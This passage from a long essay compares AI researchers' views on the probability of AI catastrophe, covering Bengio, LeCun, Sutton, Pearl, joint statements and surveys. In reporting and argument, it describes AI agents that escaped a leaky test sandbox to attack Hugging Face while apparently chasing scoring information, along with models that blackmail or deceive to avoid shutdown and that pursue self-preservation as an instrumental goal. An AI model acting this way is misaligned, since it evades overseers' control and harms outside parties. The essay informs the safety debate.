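The precautions could be dangerous too. In the FAQ, the sceptic worries that fear of extinction might lead authoritarian governments to set up total surveillance. Bengio counts the destruction of democracy among his catastrophes, so if heavy-handed AI controls carried even a 1 percent chance of that, his own rule would forbid them as well. When every option breaks the rule, someone has to estimate the size of each risk and compare them. Bengio replies in the FAQ that protecting democracy also makes AI safer, because authoritarian governments lack the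 checks that stop bad decisions. If he is right, the two aims rarely conflict.

How well the rule works depends on what Bengio uses it to support. He conceded to 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, has "any guarantees that the current approaches will fail", and concluded that researchers should try several promising ways of making AI safe. A 1 percent risk easily justifies that modest request.

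Headline writers have been less careful with his words. In May 2026 The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* restated his October 2025 remarks under a headline that ended with "within a decade". Bengio had given five to ten years for major risks to start appearing, not for extinction. The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025), a podcast interview with him, carried the line "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" An earlier example is a May 2023 BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio complains about it in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a post on why AI researchers disagree so strongly, and writes that he never said it.

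### More optimistic, but by how much?

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio credited his research at LawZero. He had felt "desperate" three years earlier and was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. The article gives no probability from before or after the change, so the size of the margin is unknown.

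His confidence comes from a design he calls Scientist AI. Companies train today's chatbots first to imitate human text and then to produce answers people like. Bengio thinks both stages can give a system goals nobody intended. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate people's claims from verified facts, so a million posts saying the Earth is flat would be evidence about the people who wrote them, not about the Earth. Developers could use the predictor to check other AI systems' actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could eventually build a capable agent from it with the same safety guarantees.

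That last step addresses an objection he had raised earlier. In 2023 he was already "quite confident" that a superhuman AI with no goals could be safe, but he warned that anyone could turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a simple program, as developers had done with ChatGPT. If the agent can be safe too, people have less reason to build a dangerous one.

In his formula, this work mainly reduces C, the risk of accidental misalignment, and may strengthen the defences in D. It does much less about B. With the illustrative inputs from the first row, cutting C to zero would lower the risk from 20 percent to 12, because people could still misuse AI on purpose. Even that assumes every developer adopts the safe design. Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands", and admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism. So his confidence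 that the problem has a solution could rise a lot while his p(doom) fell much less. Three months later he was still using the 1 percent argument.

### How he answers now

Since 2025 Bengio has relied more on what AI systems have already done. When he announced LawZero in June 2025, he described the organisation as a response to evidence of "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation" in leading models (Fortune, 2025). When the host of the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos* remarked in January 2026 that Bengio seemed pretty sure of the danger, Bengio explained how the danger arises but gave no odds. He compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger, which may or may not grow into a friendly adult.

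Bengio then got a much more dramatic example in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports his view that the summer's events had plainly made real what most people took for science fiction. He said AI systems now had goals that went against their makers' intentions and could escape confinement. The break-in is good evidence for something like C, and it came from systems much weaker than the ones he was worried about in 2023. It bears less directly on D, since the agents got past one company's defences without causing a catastrophe.

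Bengio describes the worst outcome cautiously. He told AFP in September that AI might one day no longer need people to act in the physical world, and that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". According to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he stressed that this was an extreme and added that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and the future "uncertain and debated", but gave no probability. The headline of his November CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, also has no number.

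Bengio does not seem to have announced that he would stop giving a percentage, or to have explained why he did. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, gives no p(doom) either, but it is a collective document, so we can't infer his personal reasons from it.

Bengio's comparisons have changed along with the numbers. Hinton's comparison is a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, while Bengio told the Security Council that humanity is in a car speeding blindly into dense fog, with his children and grandson beside him. A passenger in that car couldn't work out the odds of a crash, but doesn't need to know them to want the driver to slow down.

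He also asked the Council for a rule requiring developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to release. Under such a rule, Bengio wouldn't need to prove that the danger is 20 percent, or even 1 percent. But the experts would still have to decide how small a risk counts as safe, and developers would have to convince them that their system's risk is that small.

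## Why does LeCun reject the numbers?

Bengio wants developers to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it, whereas LeCun trusts developers to stop by themselves. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said in June 2023, and much of what he has said about AI risk since then relies on the same trust. He claims both that nobody can estimate the risk of machines that nobody has designed yet and that the risk is close to zero, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

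### From "preposterously ridiculous" to "zero concerns"

LeCun spoke at a press event in Paris in 2023, shortly before he and Bengio took opposite sides in the Munk debate in Toronto. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that he called the idea of AI gravely threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. Mogg, in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, quotes him applying the phrase more narrowly, to the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. So LeCun expects superhuman machines but denies that people will lose control of them.

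In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put LeCun's p(doom) below 0.01 percent, "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article does not quote him and refers readers to an online list of estimates. One such list, *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, has "less likely than an asteroid" beside his name. The comparison may well be his own, but someone else could have turned it into a percentage.

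In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote about the need to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that this was premature while nobody had even "a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. That October a Wall Street Journal reporter asked him whether people should be afraid that AIs will "soon" become powerful enough to be a hazard. He called this "complete B.S." Mind Matters quotes the question, but TechSpot's paraphrase omits "soon", which makes him appear to dismiss the danger altogether rather than only in the near term.

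When LeCun made his comparison with a nuclear holocaust, which Axios reported in September 2026, he added that any guess is a wild one. In October he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the headline, "zero concerns" refers to extinction, but in the article it refers to recent incidents with rogue AI agents. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that later that month, in Seoul, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction.

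LeCun does not call such probabilities meaningless in any of these statements. He comes closest when he says that any guess is wild, but Hinton says that too. Hinton then guesses 10 to 20 percent, while LeCun makes comparisons that put the risk far lower.

### "Nobody can know" and "almost zero"

LeCun best illustrated the estimation problem in Paris, when he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In an online argument in 2023, he wrote that people are "discussing the sex of angels" until somebody has a semi-credible design.

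If he is right about this, nobody can give a good estimate of p(doom) yet, and "practically nothing" is no better than "20 percent". An engineer in 1930 who had no idea how a turbojet would work couldn't have promised that it would hardly ever fail. In the same online argument, LeCun added that, at worst, nobody will find a way to make such machines safe, and so nobody will deploy them. This is a prediction about how companies will behave, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a design.

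The asteroid comparison is also a bold probability claim. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. On those figures, "less likely than an asteroid" means a risk below 0.0001 percent, and "a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust" means well below 0.1 percent. TechRadar's 0.01 percent falls between the two and is a hundred times the asteroid figure it is supposed to match. All of these are upper limits, so LeCun could consistently accept them all. But astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they have tracked the large ones and counted old craters. LeCun has no similar evidence for AI, and he would need to know a lot about the risk to be sure that it is below one in a million.

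Being unsure tends to push an estimate up from a figure that low. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that LeCun is right and the risk is one in a million, but gives a 10 percent chance that the true risk is 10 percent. Their overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1 percent.

Anyone who puts the odds of catastrophe at 0.01 percent would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the pessimists are wrong. It is hard to be that sure while also believing that every estimate is a wild guess.

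Others refuse to give a number without concluding that the risk is low. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* appears on the website of a book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, and the site also includes an objection to assigning a p(doom). Fortune (2026) reported in August that Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, declined to give a percentage but said the odds are not zero.

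LeCun's defenders could say that he isn't arguing from ignorance. People can imagine any number of disasters, and it is reasonable to treat one as negligible until somebody describes a believable way for it to happen. That would justify a very low figure if the stories about AI takeover were as implausible as he thinks, so his case depends on his reasons for finding them implausible.

### Does a clever machine want power?

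LeCun told the Paris audience that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines". He has called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk, and pointed out that even among humans, the smartest don't dominate. In his view, an appetite for power is separate from intelligence, so someone would have to design it into a machine, and engineers obviously won't.

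Bengio replies that a machine can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he argued that staying in operation and gaining control are "stepping stones toward almost any other goal". Researchers call these instrumental goals. An AI told to book flights can't book any if it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps it do its job, even though nobody asked it to survive. The same reasoning explains the "preservation goals" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Hinton makes the same argument when he talks about subgoals.

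Bengio also thinks developers do project human nature onto machines in a literal sense. Models learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing their own goals, and much of that text is about survival and control. A model can learn those patterns as it learns grammar.

These replies address LeCun's argument as he usually states it, but they don't show how strongly AI systems would tend to pursue instrumental goals. Taking over the world would help a system book flights only in a very abstract sense, and a system with easier ways to finish its work may never try. LeCun could accept that instrumental goals exist and still expect them to be weak or easy to train away.

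### Are today's systems on the way to human-level AI?

At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the views of two other speakers, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" human level but didn't go as far as LeCun. Amodei expected AI to take over the work of software developers very soon. In May, LeCun pointed out that AI researchers have a long history of underestimating how long machines will take to overtake people, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*.

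LeCun qualified this position in Seoul, where, 박 reports, he said that current AI mostly replays the knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software development. Those are big exceptions, because AI agents use software to break into computers, and AI companies improve their models by writing more of it. A system could therefore be dangerous without understanding the physical world as well as a house cat does.

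LeCun agrees that human-level AI will arrive eventually, so this argument supports a low p(doom) only over a short time horizon. He is also trying to make human-level AI arrive sooner through AMI Labs, and if he succeeds, this reason for reassurance will no longer hold.

### Is the risk a choice rather than a forecast?

LeCun's most interesting objection is that people make AI and can decide how to make it. It isn't "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", he wrote in late 2023, in a thread quoted by Futurism. An astronomer can forecast an asteroid's path because nobody is steering the asteroid. But asking for the odds that a future AI will be safe is more like asking an architect for the odds that a bridge will collapse before anyone has drawn it. The architect's answer would be that it depends on the design, and that the job is to design one that stands up. Seen this way, publishing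 a p(doom) could even do harm, because it encourages people to treat a choice as a fate. (It also makes an asteroid an odd thing for LeCun to compare AI with.)

He has several reasons for expecting good choices. An AI will run in a data center with an off switch. Developers can adjust language models to avoid dangerous answers. With proper safety standards, he said in Seoul, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so that no machine will suddenly gain the power to rule people.

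Bengio agrees with part of this. He writes in his essay that the outcome "is not inevitable" and that better governance and a different way of training could prevent it. But people's choices can still be predictable. Every car crash depends on decisions by drivers and manufacturers, and insurers still estimate how many there will be. Many companies are competing to build AI, and a p(doom) is partly a forecast of what they will do under that pressure. This is why Christiano's estimate of the probability of a takeover changes so much with how much effort he assumes people make to prevent one.

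The blackmail attempts that Hinton mentioned to Thompson are a reason to doubt that an off switch would work. Those models were easy enough to stop, but a more capable system might be better at persuading or deceiving whoever controls the switch. The comparison with jets also has a weakness. Engineers made air travel safe partly by investigating crashes and fixing what had gone wrong, which works only if enough people survive the first bad accident to investigate it.

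Taken together, LeCun's three arguments can justify a very small number without extreme confidence in any of them. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if all three are wrong, and that each has a 95 percent chance of being right. If they are independent, the risk is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 percent,

which is close to TechRadar's figure. But LeCun concedes that machines will outsmart people in the end, so over a long enough period the argument about language models drops out and the risk rises to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. The remaining two arguments probably aren't independent either, since a machine that did seek control would also be harder to switch off or correct. If they always fail together, the risk is 5 percent. These inputs are made up, but they show that the very low estimate depends on treating the safeguards as separate, as well as on trusting each of them.

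### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 gave both sides a real case to argue about. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control, although the immediate damage was limited. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards for the test, and describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR later investigated and found that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the test was scored.

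LeCun blames the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which developers run software they don't trust. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". The journalist Higgins (2026) gives a similar explanation in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writing that OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents properly and that they followed a logical route to an outside server.

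Bengio thinks that better security is necessary but that it doesn't address the cause. Developers train these models partly by trial and error, adjusting the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished system then acts as if it were still seeking rewards, and a more capable system is better at finding ways to get them, including ways its developers never intended. He calls this misalignment and expects it to get worse as AI improves, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

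Part of the dispute is about language. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to a viral post that described the agents as "secret AI civilizations" but agreed that they had done "unexpectedly bad things". Bengio had a similar worry. He explains in his essay that when he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that its behaviour fits that description.

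The two explanations are compatible, since poor sandboxes explain how the agents got out and training explains why they tried. LeCun is right that a well-built sandbox would have stopped them. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit the software in a test, not to attack another company. If "exactly what they've been asked to do" means pursuing a good score by any route that worked, LeCun is describing the problem that Bengio calls misalignment. The attack also counts against the "projection" argument, since the agents didn't need a lust for power to carry it out. However, these models had their safeguards off and were being tested on hacking, so the attack is weaker evidence about how a model would behave in ordinary work such as accounting.

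The incident counts most against the idea that developers won't build what they know to be unsafe. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This strongly supports LeCun's view that the break-in was preventable. But it also means that OpenAI carried on after its own employees had seen the problem, which is a bad sign for a plan that depends on companies stopping themselves.

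It is much harder to infer the odds of extinction from the break-in. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems weren't yet capable of making humanity lose control, according to Axios, and a break-in with limited damage at one company doesn't overturn that. How far it should change anyone's p(doom) depends on how much more likely such an event is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose it is three times as likely. Someone who began at 10 percent had odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Someone who began at 0.01 percent moves only to about 0.03 percent. So even if Bengio and LeCun agreed completely about the strength of the evidence, it could alarm Bengio and barely change LeCun's estimate.

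But they probably disagree about its strength. LeCun would say that careless security leads to break-ins in either kind of world, so the factor is near 1 and nobody should change their estimate much. Bengio expects the behaviour to get worse as models improve and would presumably choose a larger factor, though neither has given one.

### Who gains from which answer?

LeCun also objects that talk of extinction harms people. He told Axios in May that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will wipe out humanity. If so, that is a good reason to be careful about stating odds in public, but it has no bearing on what the odds are.

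LeCun often attributes the warnings to the motives of the people who give them. In 2023 he accused Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman of lobbying for rules that would suit their own companies. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes AI risk very seriously. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had been hyping the dangers since GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to keep control and make open models, whose weights anyone can download, illegal. Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

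GPT-2 is a reasonable example of an overdone warning. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026) reports that OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of the model's output out of 10, giving the full model 6.91 and a version half the size 6.72. But this case involved fake news in 2019, so it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction from much stronger systems.

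LeCun's accusations against Amodei are also hard to reconcile. In 2025, according to The Decoder, he said Amodei was either dishonest or suffering from a superiority complex, and called him "deluded" about AI's dangers. He told Forlini the same in October 2026, a few weeks before accusing Amodei of a long-running scheme. If Amodei is deluded, he believes the warnings, which he need not do if he is scheming. LeCun also calls the doom talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which would make it a strange choice for people who only want to sell AI.

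LeCun has interests of his own. When he dismissed the danger in 2024, he was working for Meta, and PC Gamer ran the story under a headline calling this the attitude to expect from a company with "so much skin in the AI game". Constantin (2026) points out in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun now chairs a company that builds world models for industry. His warning that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" is fair, but he has a matching interest in talking down his competitors' products. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began with $30 million in funding, according to The Next Web, and donors have more reason to support it if they think today's AI is dangerous. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, which makes a commercial motive harder to find, though he also benefits from being the best-known person to warn about AI.

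LeCun and Bengio both seem to have held their beliefs before they founded organisations based on them, so their interests are poor evidence that either is insincere. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim, such as a company's account of what an unreleased model can do, or its assurance that it would stop if it found a model unsafe.

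## Where do other laureates stand, and why do joint statements carry no number?

Richard Sutton, another laureate, shares LeCun's suspicion of the motives behind the warnings. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that fear of AI is overdone and that people and organisations who gain from the fear are stoking it. Sutton and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. They wrote the field's standard textbook together, but they disagree about AI's dangers.

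### Sutton expects a succession and welcomes it

After the award, Sutton said that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown" (BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*). He mainly feared that people would blame AI for the world's problems, and he was disappointed in fellow researchers who were helping them do it. He gave a one in four chance that someone would create human-like intelligence by 2030, and an even chance by 2040. So he is willing to put odds on something that has never happened, but he estimated only the first factor in the formula P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI).

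He came closer to supplying the second in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he argued in four steps that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans. His steps were that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

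Sutton called these steps "clear and sure to happen". If AI takes power from people for good, humanity loses control of its future, which is one of the two outcomes that count as an existential catastrophe. Read literally, Sutton's p(doom) over a long enough period could be higher than Hinton's. How much higher depends on whether augmented humans still count as humanity and how likely he thinks they are to be the ones who take over.

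He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad but encouraged people to think positively about it. He ranked the arrival of designed intelligence with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. At an event in Singapore he was more confident, predicting that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good", NUS News reported.

Sutton and LeCun therefore dismiss the warnings for incompatible reasons. LeCun says intelligence doesn't lead to dominance, while the fourth step of Sutton's argument is that it eventually does. On this point Sutton agrees with Hinton about what will happen but disagrees about whether it would be bad. His answer to a survey question about the probability of "permanent loss of human control" might well place him among the pessimists.

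Patel accepted all four steps and was still worried. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since anyone who objects would have to live with it anyway. He is also wary of attempts to steer the outcome from above. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 talk in which he urged people to meet AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

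Sutton's way of answering is the closest of the four to rejecting the question. He objects to the word "doom" but apparently not to probabilities.

### Barto, Yao and Pearl

Barto warns about AI without giving a number. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he told the Financial Times. He told Brodsky, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, that getting AI to act on human values is "a non-trivial problem" and that he had no prescription for it. He also wants designers to specify rewards carefully, so that a system doesn't find an unexpected and harmful way to earn them. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero could reasonably share these concerns. Barto also signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, nearly two years before his award, which is better evidence that he takes extinction seriously.

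Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, also warns of AI risk without giving a probability. In 2025 he said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to "existential risks", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In June 2025 the South China Morning Post reported his view that AI was beginning to "cross boundaries".

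In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin (2025) reports Yao's more distinctive argument, which is that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will always put a list in order, but nobody can prove that a language model will never deceive its user. The lack of a proof doesn't make deception likely, and Yao doesn't give a probability for it. He said that nobody can predict how AI will change society, but that people everywhere could live better if governments managed its safety well.

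Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award for work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, rejects putting a number on the risk more clearly than any other laureate here, including LeCun. In January 2026, in the Making Sense episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, Sam Harris asked him whether a self-improving AI could escape human control and endanger humanity. "I don't see any computational impediments to that horrifying dream," Pearl replied. But he said that anyone who gives odds of 20 percent or 5 percent "cannot put a number there", because there is no technical way to predict whether people will be able to control such a system.

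Harris contrasted AI with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They were able to calculate the chance and found it was close to zero. Pearl argues that AI researchers have no such calculation. His view carries some weight because he developed much of the mathematics that computers use to reason under uncertainty. His objection applies to low estimates, including LeCun's, as much as to high ones.

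Pearl agrees with LeCun that larger language models won't lead to human-level AI. He describes causal knowledge as a ladder with three rungs: noticing that things go together, predicting what an action will do, and working out what would have happened otherwise. You can't use data from one rung to answer questions on the next without extra assumptions. A language model that discusses a medical treatment mostly draws on what doctors have written about it, so people have already done the causal reasoning.

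But Pearl doesn't share LeCun's confidence about whatever comes after language models. He told Harris that any intelligent system has to explore its surroundings, as a baby in a crib plays with a toy to find out why it makes a noise. People would be part of those surroundings, and he sees nothing to stop the system from playing with them too. LeCun argues that nobody will build in a desire for power, but Pearl's argument requires only curiosity, which engineers have good reason to build in. Pearl claims only that a takeover is possible.

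Two more laureates signed the 2023 statement. Martin Hellman is a cryptographer, and Joseph Sifakis won for work on checking that computer systems behave correctly. Sifakis has since warned of a slower harm, telling Li, Zheng and Cheng (2025) in *Dialogue with Turing Award winner* that people who leave decisions to AI out of laziness risk weakening their judgement and free will.

About 80 people have won the Turing Award, and most of them have no well-known position on AI catastrophe. A count of known positions would show more laureates worried than not, but it would leave out most of the group. Open letters also make one side easier to find, because they list those who signed and not those who declined.

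### What the laureates have signed

| Date | Document | Laureates involved | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Hinton, Bengio, Hellman, Sifakis, Barto (before his award) | None |
| May 2024 | "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in *Science* | Hinton, Bengio, Yao | None |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Hinton, Bengio, Yao | None |
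| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Bengio (chair) | None |
| October 2026 | Letter on containing AI models that can hack | Hinton, Bengio | None reported |

The 2023 statement is a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They compare how much effort these problems deserve but don't estimate how likely extinction is. The Center for AI Safety blurred this difference in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

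People with very different estimates could sign the sentence. Someone who put the risk from AI at one in a thousand over a century, as Ord does for nuclear war, could reasonably want both risks to have the same priority. So could someone who put the risk from AI at 50 percent, 500 times higher. LeCun also compares AI with nuclear war, but to argue that AI is much less of a worry. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the sentence did not indicate how severe the risks were or who should deal with them.

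The *Science* paper is more detailed. It warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and proposes research and regulation to prevent it, but does not estimate how likely that loss is.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A note beneath it lists "potential human extinction" among the concerns. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. In its press release, Bengio said that scientists must learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Taken literally, this standard is much stricter than his refusal to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction. The signatories avoid choosing a tolerable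 level of risk by leaving that judgement to a future consensus, but the scientists who form it will still have to decide what counts as safe.

The October 2026 letter addresses a more immediate problem, the containment of models capable of hacking. Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists want a new global organisation to set containment standards for these models and keep a record of escapes, as Constantin reported. The Reuters headline, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), goes further, since enforcing standards takes more power than setting them. According to Kervin's *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (2026), the signatories also want developers to cut such models off from the internet by default.

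The letter came out on 13 October, the day The Guardian published Hinton's bus comparison. Hinton used a percentage in an interview, but the letter he backed seems to rely on recent incidents instead. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) contains a forecast, but it is about hacking.

### How the safety report handles disagreement

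The International AI Safety Report has a different purpose from the letters. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park to summarise the scientific evidence, and it makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition states clearly that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

The first edition, published in January 2025, had already explained why it couldn't be as clear about the future. Experts disagreed greatly about how likely losing control was within several years. Some thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group gave it a modest likelihood but wanted to take it seriously because the harm would be so great.

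Describing the range of opinion like this tells readers more than an average would. An average of 15 percent could come from a group in which everyone says 15, or from one in which most say nearly zero and a few say 90. Governments might respond quite differently to the two. If the experts all agree, more discussion among them probably wouldn't help much, but if they are that divided, somebody is badly wrong and it would be very useful to find out who.

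### Why leave the number out?

The organisers' reasons for keeping the 2023 statement short partly explain why it carries no number. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times that they wanted to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter for much the same reason.

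The odds were probably among those specifics, though this is an inference. Krueger thinks the end of humanity is "more likely than not" on the current trajectory, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Axios reported that Amodei, another signatory, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Most signatories would have thought a joint figure was wrong, and the organisers would also have needed a rule for pooling the estimates.

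Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because everyone who puts the risk above 1 percent could have signed a sentence that calls it "at least 1 percent". But newspapers would probably have reported that experts put the risk at 1 percent, which is far below what Krueger believes, and anyone who shares Pearl's view of such numbers would have refused to sign. These are guesses about the drafters' reasoning, since Hendrycks spoke only about specifics in general.

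The laureates do include numbers or forecasts in some of the statements they sign. Before the Bletchley summit, Yao and other scientists signed a statement that called AI an existential risk in the coming decades and asked developers to spend 30 percent of their research budgets on safety. In April 2026 Yao and Bengio took part in a London meeting whose participants signed a warning that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

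These numbers have practical advantages over a p(doom). A government can write a 30 percent budget rule into law and check whether companies follow it. By spring 2027, people will have a reasonable idea whether the forecast about cyberattacks was right. Scientists probably find it easier to agree on claims like these, although that too is an inference.

The International AI Safety Report probably omits a probability of extinction more because the evidence is too limited than because of its mandate. Officials might mistake a figure in a government-backed report for a measurement, but a mandate to review evidence for governments doesn't rule out probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar mandate and defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent. It can do this because climate scientists have long records of observations and physical models to test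 against them. Researchers have neither for loss of control of AI.

The drafters may also have wanted to avoid an argument about one figure. After Huang attacked Hinton's estimate, Hinton had to explain what he had meant by it. If the containment letter had included a p(doom), critics could have attacked the number and ignored the proposal to block hacking models from the internet, a proposal that makes sense even to someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible. That risk would have been a good reason to leave the number out, whether or not the drafters thought of it.

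Another, simpler difference between interviews and letters is that an interview commits only the speaker. When journalists ask Hinton for a number, he usually gives one, often calling it a guess, and he can add whatever caveats he likes. Someone who signs a letter has to accept the same words as hundreds of other people, with no chance to explain that the figure is just gut feeling.

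## Do surveys and forecasting studies support any of these numbers?

Surveys can collect the odds that joint letters leave out, because respondents don't have to agree on a figure. The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a round of questions from May and June 2026. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In this round, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.

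The table gives the median expert's answers. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The choice of scenario makes a fivefold difference by 2100.

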